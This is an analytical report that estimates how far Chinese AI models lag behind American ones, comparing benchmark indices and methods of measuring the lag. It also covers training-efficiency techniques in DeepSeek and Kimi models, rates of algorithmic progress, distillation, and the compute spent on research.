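The ECI supports CAISI's figure for this model, however. V4 Pro scored 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150, which gives a lag of eight and a half months. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 151.0, which put it only about five months behind. CAISI described V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI's eight-month estimate is probably good for DeepSeek but somewhat too long for China as a whole.

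### Public and held-out tests

The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varied greatly between tests. The last column of the table divides GPT-5.5's odds of success by V4 Pro's, which partly corrects for some tests being easier than others. It omits the three mathematics competitions because both models scored at least 96% on them, so the ratio would mostly reflect rounding.

| Test | What it measures | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Ratio of odds |
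|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% | 5.2 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 44% | 78% | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% | 4.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 96% | 2.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 74% | 81% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research problems | 74% | 79% | 1.3 |

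These ratios are well below 12.5, at least partly because each test averages over easy and hard tasks, which dilutes the difference. PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 are held-out tests, whose organisers keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, though some outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. V4 Pro did much worse on both than on the public tests in the lower half of the table. It also did badly on the hacking challenges, although CAISI estimated that result from a subset of the tasks. DeepSeek's own report included none of the three tests in the upper half.

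One explanation is that some developers tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI says that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers push harder to improve public scores. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Distillation might also raise scores on well-known tests more than it raises general ability. If either explanation is right, indices built on public tests understate the lag.

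Chinese models don't necessarily fall far behind on private tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 1543 on AA-Briefcase, second only to Claude Fable 5 at 1574. AA-Briefcase tests office work across thousands of files, and the company keeps all its data private. If the ratings use the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons between the two. Kimi K3 averaged nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, so part of its score may come from heavy computing during the test. Still, given that score, CAISI's results for V4 Pro may reflect a weakness of that model more than of Chinese models generally.

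### Percentages and votes

The smallest reported gaps come from measures that aren't expressed in months. Stanford University researchers put the American lead on Arena at 2.7% in March 2026. Arena users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and the site turns their votes into ratings. A percentage difference between these ratings means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing any votes. If the leader had a rating of 1,500, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, and users would prefer its answer about 56% of the time.

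Votes also measure what users prefer, which can differ from how well a model does a task. A user may prefer a clear, confident answer to a correct one, and may not notice a fault in a program that looks right. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, within hours of its launch. On the same day, it was more than four months behind on the ECI. Both results could be accurate, since a model can write programs that people like before it catches up on harder work.

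Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, measures the US-China gap on LiveBench, a set of tests with a maximum score of 100. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October it had fallen to 3%, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scoring 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

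This probably reflects real progress, but it can't show how far behind in time Chinese developers are. Fogelson and colleagues showed that the gap on any capped score eventually closes even if the follower keeps falling further behind in time. A gap of 2.3 points on LiveBench would mean a lag of a year if the best American score took a year to rise that much, but only a month if it took a month. The 3% gap also grows to about 14% when measured by failures, since DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic's fell 16.6 points short. Only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese.

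The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers better evidence that the lag was shrinking in mid-2026, because it measured the lag in months. NDTV reported in July that the institute found leading Chinese open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, it had estimated a lag of six to ten months. The ECI shows a similar decline over the first eight months of 2026. AISI places V4 Pro at most seven months behind and its American counterpart, CAISI, places it eight months behind, but neither method is precise enough for a one-month difference to be meaningful.

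UK AISI and CAISI also worked together on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release. It compares models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a complete working attack. Governments worried about cyberattacks need such a direct test more than a general index, but results on one skill are weak evidence about the overall lag.

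In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian complains that commentators keep describing China as catching up although evaluations consistently put its models months behind. Both descriptions were accurate in the summer of 2026, when Chinese models were still months behind but the lag was shrinking.

### Eight points, four months

Epoch AI also tracks how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It found that the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. In the later period, the best open model was on average 8 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

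Those two results for 2026 seem to conflict. Epoch AI's matching method gives a lag of only four months, but at 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to rise by 8 points. Epoch AI also notes that 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that an open model has caught up. It recalculates the scores many times, using a new random sample of the test results each time. An open model counts as having matched an earlier closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. An open model can therefore "match" a closed model that is probably better, if the data don't clearly show that it is. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose by two months, to six. At 14 points a year, the lenient rule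 is like giving the open model an extra 2.3 points.

The remaining month probably comes from rounding and uneven progress. The frontier rises in jumps when companies release models, but dividing by 14 assumes steady progress. The stricter result of six months is therefore close to the seven from the simple conversion. Four months is a reasonable estimate of something different, namely how recently the leaders were too close to the best open model for the tests to separate them.

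The choice of method also affects the lag measured for a single model. These are four ways of measuring Kimi K3's lag at its release on 16 July 2026.

| Method | Reference point | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Time since a comparable American model | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 1.6 |
| Time since another comparable American model | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 2.8 |
| Time since an American model first scored higher on the ECI | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 |
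| Time since the fitted American trend passed its score | About 10 February 2026 | 5.1 |

The first two rows use models that Artificial Analysis (2026) described as comparable to Kimi K3. Neither was the first American model at that level on the ECI, so counting from their release dates understates the lag. The last two rows show the more relevant measure, how long ago the American frontier was where the Chinese one is now. The trend line is less sensitive to the timing of individual releases, but it assumes steady progress. Using release dates avoids that assumption, but those dates can shift by months when one company brings a launch forward or delays it.

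None of these methods counts unreleased models. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed developers sometimes withhold their best models for commercial or safety reasons, so these comparisons may understate their lead.

The lag between open and closed models also differs somewhat from the lag between China and the United States. Over almost the same years, Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by three months and Chinese models trailed American ones by seven. The lenient matching rule probably explains part of that difference. The rest may come from American open models, since Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, scored more than 3 points higher on the ECI than the best Chinese model of the time. By 2026 the leading open models were mostly Chinese, so the open-weight figures are a better guide to China's position than before.

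### Since October 2026

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into its Intelligence Index. Chinese companies seemed close to the frontier in July 2026, when Kimi K3 entered the index in third place with a score of 57, but by late November they no longer did. Tom's Hardware reported on 27 November that Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 and that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, behind models from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

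The July and November scores are on different scales because Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index on 27 October, with two new tests and three upgraded ones. Private datasets now make up most of the index for the first time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is not necessarily worse than its older Kimi K3, even though its score of 47 is ten points below Kimi K3's score in July. The 18-point gap in November also doesn't show that the lag in months has grown, because nobody has yet published how fast the frontier rises on version 5.

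Such revisions can reopen a gap even if the lag hasn't changed, because the company replaces tests on which most models score near the maximum with harder ones. Artificial Analysis had already done this for version 4.0, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, when it dropped three tests of general knowledge, competition mathematics and competition coding. The additions included GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares the documents and spreadsheets that two models produce, and AA-Omniscience, which tests whether a model can answer technical questions without making things up. According to Tom's Hardware, AA-Omniscience has counted against Chinese models since the latest change.

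New American models also widened the gap. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on version 5 the day after its introduction, and Fable 5.2 replaced it within a month. Results for July's models on version 5 would help show how much of the change came from these releases and how much from the new tests.

Measured in months, the gap looked less dramatic in the autumn. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI report that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, close to the average for 2023 to 2025, and a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware itself projects that the lag will reach as much as nine months, because Chinese companies have less access to rented chips and American companies have made distillation harder. It also reports that Zhipu, the developer of GLM, has postponed releases. Fable 5.2 has probably widened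 the gap since Epoch AI's comparison, but a new Chinese flagship could narrow it again as quickly as Kimi K3 did in July.

### How the forecasts did

Heim's forecast that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025 was wrong, as measured by the ECI. DeepSeek R1 came close in January, when it was 3 points behind o1 and about a month late. By the end of the year, the gap was 8.6 points and the lag was eight and a half months. Heim's argument about export controls mainly concerned China's total compute, so it doesn't depend on this forecast. Supporters of the controls could cite his error as a sign that he underestimated the controls' effect on frontier models, although the ECI record alone doesn't show why the gap grew.

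Kevin Xu, an investor who writes about American and Chinese technology, forecast that the gap would widen in 2026. On the ECI, it narrowed between January and September, from 8.6 points to 5.2 and from 8.5 months to 5.9. Results since October fit his forecast better, but if Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months is right, the lag in the autumn was still shorter than at the start of the year. Whether his forecast holds for the full year may depend on whether the gap is measured in points or months, and on how Fable 5.2 compares with the best Chinese model in December.

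The opposite forecast, that the lag would disappear, has been no more accurate. In July, when the lag was shrinking, Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told NDTV that it had fallen from ten months to four and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". He was extrapolating from a few months in which Chinese companies had released several strong models. Four months later, every major American developer was ahead of the Chinese companies on Artificial Analysis's index.

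Epoch AI's trend can be used to check the newest forecast, the nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware expects. If American models keep improving at the same pace, the frontier will reach about 170 on the ECI on 1 January 2027, on the scale of the September data. If the best Chinese model scores about 163 on that date, it will be six months behind the trend, and if it scores about 159, it will be nine months behind. Those scores are only 4 points apart, and the 90% interval for Kimi K3's score is 5 points wide, so one new model may not be enough to distinguish a six-month lag from a nine-month one.

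## How have developers with less compute stayed close?

Developers with less compute have stayed close by training efficiently, pursuing capabilities that others had already reached, and, to an unknown extent, training on the outputs of other companies' models. They have also kept adding compute, which accounts of their efficiency often leave out.

If compute grows at the rates discussed earlier, fivefold a year for an American leader and 1.9-fold for a Chinese developer, these methods would have to make the Chinese developer's annual efficiency growth factor 2.6 times the leader's to keep the ratio of effective compute constant. If the leader's efficiency triples each year, the Chinese developer's would have to rise almost eightfold.

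### What made DeepSeek V3 cheap

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, but it uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most of its layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores and to a shared expert that handles every token.

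If the router favours a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on adding an adjustable number to each expert's score. It lowered the number when the expert had too many tokens and raised it when the expert had too few.

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^24. Using all 671 billion parameters on every token would have taken 18 times as much. A model trained that way would also have been better than V3, so the saving from sparse experts is smaller at equal performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts it at about twofold, based on earlier studies.

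DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and which the chips can process about twice as fast. Rounding errors can spoil a long training run, so the company kept some steps at higher precision. To cope with the H800's slow links, it scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data travelled between them.

The report gives the time and cost of each stage, assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

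| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs for about 56 days. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that Meta used about eight times as many for Llama 3 405B.

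These figures are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard scaling formulas to V3 and estimated that training took about 2.5 million GPU-hours, a little below the reported 2.8 million. It concludes that V3's design still follows the scaling laws.

The $5.6 million covers only the official training of V3, and DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also appears to exclude the training of R1, which DeepSeek used to teach V3 during post-training. The figure is based on the rental price of GPUs, not the cost of building a cluster or paying a research team. If DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, as in the reports that Amodei repeated, the V3 run used less than 1% of the GPU-hours those chips could provide in a year. The $5.6 million is therefore comparable to the cost of another model's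 final training run, but not to OpenAI's research budget.

Sparse layers and low precision each saved a lot of compute, but a developer can't make the same saving twice. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles a chip's speed, and few bits are left to remove after that. DeepSeek's next model stored most of its experts in 4 bits, which reduced memory use but didn't increase speed on existing chips. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could make those operations a third more efficient.

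### What DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 added

DeepSeek's later savings apply mostly to long inputs. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, and its attention mechanism uses them each time the model produces a new token. With long documents, this takes up much of the compute and memory.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layer that reduce this work. One merges neighbouring entries in the store and then reads only the most relevant of them. The other merges far more entries and reads everything that remains. With a million tokens of input, V4 Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its storage. The smaller V4 Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the storage.

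These savings matter more now that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of training compute, because the model generates many long attempts at each task during that stage. They matter much less for short texts, and they don't reduce the number of parameters to train.

DeepSeek also used much more compute. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the same six-operations rule gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. That is almost three times as much as V3 used 16 months earlier, a growth rate of about 2.2x a year. At the fivefold-a-year trend, it would have grown 8.5 times over the same period. This rough estimate leaves out post-training, but it suggests that DeepSeek's runs have grown at about the same pace as China's total compute.

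V4 Flash shows progress in DeepSeek's pre-training methods. Its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than V3's, yet in DeepSeek's internal tests its base model beat that of V3.2, a later member of the V3 family, on most benchmarks. The saving in compute by itself is far short of eightfold, however. DeepSeek estimates that V4 Pro is still three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

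Kimi K3 is larger. Moonshot's technical report lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and 896 routed experts, 16 of which process each token. Two of its components are also new. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Kimi Delta Attention reduces the memory and computation needed for long inputs, and Attention Residuals let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers instead of weighting them all equally.

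Moonshot says that these changes, together with better data and training recipes, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into model improvement as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. If that figure is right, Moonshot's efficiency grew at about the usual pace for the industry, which would not be enough to make up for slower growth in compute.

K3 probably also took a much bigger training run. NVIDIA lists the size of K3's training data as undisclosed, so nobody outside Moonshot can calculate how much compute it took. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, pre-training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-4 and almost five times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking. K3's price doesn't suggest a cheap model either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) contrasts K3 sharply with R1, because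 Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens and did not sell K3 as a discount substitute.

### How fast does training get cheaper?

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year, but estimates of the rate range from threefold to 60-fold. The estimates use different data and don't all measure the same thing.

| Estimate | What it covers | Annual reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
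| Ho and others, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | |
| Amodei, January 2025 | A guess about current progress | 4x | |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models at the capability frontier | 6x | 1–50x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the best algorithms for their time | 9x | 3–40x |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up, median of capability levels | 16x | |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up, weighted average | 60x | |

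Ho and colleagues reached their sixfold estimate by using the slope from Meta's Llama models to calculate how much of the frontier's improvement came from extra compute, then attributing the rest to better methods. The first two Llama families imply fivefold and fourfold reductions a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold.

By their central estimate, a developer with access to every new method but no growth in compute would gain about 0.3 points a year on their scale. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 points a year, so that developer would make only a little over half of the frontier's progress.

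MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is closer to the follower's situation, because it measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each level, the analysis tracks the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights was 60-fold. The post's forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

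That interval is so wide that the forecast is compatible with almost any view of the controls. The central figures may also be too high. Newer models may have had more tuning for well-known tests, and reasoning models move some of the work from training to use, so a model trained with less compute can cost more to run. In comments on the full post, a defender of the estimate points out that the rate is still 16- to 26-fold at three capability levels that don't include some of the disputed models.

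DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5 on the ECI eight and a half months later, which allows a rough check of the rate. If GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, V4 Pro's pre-training took about a seventh as much, which implies a 15-fold reduction a year in the compute needed for the same capability. If DeepSeek used as much compute again on post-training, the implied reduction is about sixfold. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, so this one comparison can't establish the rate, but it makes a rate well above threefold plausible for followers.

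The lower estimates agree with one another more closely than the evidence warrants. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three sources that imply halving times of six to eight months. One is Amodei's guess, and another is based on the falling price of using models, not on the compute needed to train them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also says that most of the improvement may come from better data rather than new algorithms.

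### Why repeating a capability costs less

The first developer to reach a capability has to find out which methods work at scale, and some large training runs disappoint, as GPT-4.5's seems to have done. A follower can learn from the results without paying for the runs. It also knows that the capability is achievable and can use methods and data that have become available since.

The first model to reach a given capability level also rarely does so with the least possible compute. A leader in a hurry will accept some waste to release a model sooner, whereas later developers can look for ways to reach the same level with less. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, and it probably partly explains why MIRI's catch-up rates are so much higher than estimates of progress at the frontier.

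If the compute needed for a known capability falls 15-fold a year, a developer with a seventh of the compute the leader originally used will match that capability after about eight and a half months. A developer with a twentieth will need 13 months. At that rate, each halving of the developer's compute adds about three months to the delay. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, each halving adds almost five months, and if it falls threefold, almost eight.

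Very fast catch-up progress makes the lag much less sensitive to the compute gap, though the lag still grows as the gap widens. This may be why Chinese developers could stay within months of the frontier with a small fraction of the compute. But catching up takes less compute only for capabilities that someone has already demonstrated. A developer that tried to overtake the leader would have to spend compute on its own mistakes.

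### Do the biggest developers gain more from new methods?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* claims that better algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and his co-authors trained small language models with and without well-known improvements, and measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 3 means the new method needs a third of the compute to match the old one.

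Most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain. Several changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate gains. The 2024 study in the table above had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, far more than these changes could explain.

Gundlach and his co-authors attribute most of the difference to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. The larger was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they required better performance. They projected a 352-fold advantage for a 2023 training run. The other change was a better balance between model size and training data, which gave a 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Together the two account for 88% of the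 gains in their reconstruction, measured on a logarithmic scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* seems to overstate this evidence by calling it conclusive. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth of what V3 uses for a single token, so the 352-fold figure extrapolates far beyond the models tested. The work also stops at 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

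By contrast, the earlier paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, found little sign that better algorithms had changed how strongly performance improves with scale. Ho and colleagues wanted to test this on newer models but didn't have enough data.

Even if Gundlach and his co-authors are right, their result is less relevant to China than it first seems. DeepSeek and OpenAI both use Transformers, so neither gains an advantage over the other from having dropped LSTMs. The measured gain also depends heavily on the baseline. In an example from the paper, a series of ever-larger Transformers with sparse experts appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold.

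Developers with more compute would pull ahead if the next major method also worked best at a scale that others couldn't reach. They might be the only ones to notice it, since such a method can look unimpressive in small experiments.

### What distillation transfers

In the simplest form of distillation, a "student" model learns from text written by a "teacher" model. DeepSeek did something like this with its own models when it used R1 to teach V3 to check its work and reconsider its answers. DeepSeek says this notably improved V3's reasoning, and all of V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours.

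DeepSeek used a more elaborate form for V4. It first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, and then had a single student learn from all of them. The student writes an answer $y$ and the teacher judges how likely it would have been to write the same text. Training reduces the quantity

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim S}\left[\log\frac{S(y)}{T(y)}\right]$$

where $S(y)$ and $T(y)$ are the probabilities that the student and teacher assign to the answer. It is large when the student often writes things that the teacher would not. DeepSeek could calculate it exactly because it owned the teachers. A company that pays to use a rival's model usually gets text and few or no probabilities, so it has less to learn from.

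Distillation from a rival is better suited to post-training than to pre-training. At Kimi K3's price, 10 billion tokens of output would cost $150,000, a trivial sum for a large developer, but that is only 0.03% of the 33 trillion tokens used to pre-train V4 Pro. Buying all 33 trillion at the same price would cost about $495 million. A developer can use a rival's output to train a model to approach a problem or use a tool, but the developer still needs a good base model and the chips to train and run it.

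Anthropic's allegation of large-scale distillation by Chinese developers is hard for outsiders to check. The company is well placed to see how customers use its models, but public documents can't show how much distillation contributed. DeepSeek's V3 report describes V3 learning from R1 and doesn't mention a rival's model as a teacher. Moonshot hasn't disclosed K3's training datasets or how it collected them.

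The uncertainty also affects estimates of efficiency. A distilled model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher, so counting only the student's training makes the developer's methods look more efficient than they are. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation for this reason. If Chinese models learned a lot from American ones, some of their apparent efficiency comes from the compute used to train the American models.

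Distillation can shorten a lag because the developer skips part of the search that produced the teacher model's behaviour. It can't produce a lead by itself, because it requires a better model to imitate. A student model can beat its teacher at particular tasks if its developer adds reinforcement learning or better data, but the extra ability then comes from the developer's own work and compute. In Gan's model, copying also slows as the gap closes.

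Distillation could keep pace with growing compute needs as long as leaders keep selling access to their best models, because stronger models produce better outputs to train on. Leaders can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, watching for unusual use and showing less of a model's reasoning. They can also delay the release of their strongest models, though that costs them revenue. Models already trained through distillation would keep their capabilities, so the effect of these measures on the lag would probably appear over the next few releases.

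### Does scarcity cause innovation?

DeepSeek clearly made some design choices because its chips were limited. In V3, it limited how many servers could process a single token, which reduced network traffic. Running communication and calculation at the same time was also especially valuable on the H800, whose links were slow directly because of export rules. DeepSeek removed the server limit in V4 after redesigning how it divided work between chips, which suggests that the limit had been more a compromise than a better way to build a model.

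Moonshot may have done similar work. In its launch post for Kimi K3, it says that an early version of the model did most of the team's optimisation of low-level chip software. Its tests of this ability included a non-Nvidia accelerator. Moonshot also says it chose K3's number formats so the model would run on a broad range of hardware. Developers with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips have less reason to do this work, although many still want alternatives to Nvidia.

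But scarcity doesn't explain most of the well-known methods. DeepSeek's report compares its sparse layers with those of GShard, an earlier system from Google, a company that has never faced a chip shortage like China's. Low-precision training also has a long history, and DeepSeek links the technique's development to advances in hardware. *Kimi K2* (2025) attributes Moonshot's effort to learn more from each token to a growing shortage of high-quality human data, which American developers also face.

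Reasoning models are harder to reconcile with the scarcity argument. Their roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute is larger than the saving from sparse experts or low precision, and OpenAI introduced the first one while it had far more compute than DeepSeek. OpenAI may also have been short of compute for what it wanted to do, but if every developer counts as short of compute, scarcity can't explain why one innovates more than another.

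Rich developers also have a strong motive to save. A method that cuts training costs by 10% is worth ten times as much to a company with a budget of $10 billion as to one with a budget of $1 billion. Scarcity changes which savings are most urgent. It pushes a company to work on slow links, limited memory and unfamiliar chips, so scarcity probably explains the direction of some Chinese research better than its overall speed.

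A proper test would compare how fast efficiency improves at restricted and unrestricted developers, but American companies publish too little for that. Moonshot's 2.5-fold figure can't replace that comparison, because it is self-reported and covers only two of the company's own models.

Even when scarcity does lead to a better method, the advantage may not last, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their techniques and other developers use them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a much smaller model, describes replacing the attention method from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next with Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention in test models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Loss fell by about 0.02 and mathematics scores rose by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, so the team adopted it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can apply the same published techniques on larger clusters, and they reveal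 much less about their own methods.

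## Does a shortage slow the research behind the next model?

A compute shortage probably slows a developer's research, but nobody has measured whether the slowdown gets worse from one generation to the next, which is what compounding in the strict sense requires. The slowdown could compound in four ways. A developer short of compute can run fewer experiments and fewer of the AI systems that now help with research. It can also serve fewer paying customers, which leaves it less revenue to spend on chips, and it may lose researchers to richer rivals.

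### Compute for experiments

Final training runs account for a small part of developers' spending on research and development (R&D) compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). About $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

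The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI made its own estimate of the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The cost is $130 million with all the low values and $1.2 billion with all the high ones. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the R&D total.

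Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Left for other R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
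| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

OpenAI therefore had about 24 times as much compute as Z.ai for experiments and other research. If followers can skip some experiments by learning from the leader, final training runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute than of the leader's. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern, but its share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

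The most direct testimony about a shortage comes from Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models until March 2026. In remarks at a Beijing conference on 10 January, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Lin said that American compute might exceed China's by one to two orders of magnitude, and that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of it into next-generation research. At Alibaba, by contrast, "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute." Almost three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to R&D.

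Lin gave no figures. Alibaba's situation partly reflects its business, since the Qwen team also serves the varied customers of Alibaba's cloud division. Lin described a single moment, so his remarks don't show whether the squeeze on research was getting worse.

He also said his team had coped in 2023 by testing ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters, because running every experiment on one with 7 billion would have taken too much compute. He thought poorer developers had to design their algorithms and infrastructure together, while rich ones had little reason to. Still, when the moderator asked how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in three to five years, he said 20% and called that very optimistic.

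Another speaker, Zhipu's founder Tang Jie, said the gap with the United States might be widening. Mint reported this as a sign of a chip bottleneck. But in ChinaTalk's fuller transcript, Tang's reason is that most American models are closed, so China's success with open models makes the gap look smaller than it is.

### How much compute did past innovations need?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers the best evidence that a shortage need not stop research. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including some that each company had carried over from earlier versions. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original research paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

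Most of these innovations took little compute to develop by current standards. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. V3's pre-training took about 80,000 times as much. A quarter of the innovations took almost no FLOP, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and researchers can check the result without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for splitting training across many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

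Barnett then calculated that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap at the total operations used to train GPT-2. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because their existing hardware is probably sufficient.

Losing half of all innovations could still be serious if they were the important ones, and Barnett doesn't weight them by how much compute they saved. But he assumes a cap on every developer. If only one had been restricted, it could have read about the innovations it couldn't develop itself, because their inventors published them.

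The compute needs of future innovations are harder to predict. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP required grew 2.5x a year. Across the whole dataset, the hardware required grew 2.1x a year. Barnett projects that a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, almost a third of the compute used to pre-train V3. He accepts that caps at that level might slow progress. The hardware requirement is growing slightly faster than China's total compute, though from a low base.

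Barnett's data also have a large gap, because they cover only the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation. They leave out failed ideas and the later tests that show whether a method works in a large model. The sample also includes no methods from closed American models and none from post-training, which takes a growing share of compute. It may take little compute to find a good idea but a lot to learn which of many ideas work at scale, which would explain how OpenAI could spend $4.5 billion in a year on compute outside its final training runs.

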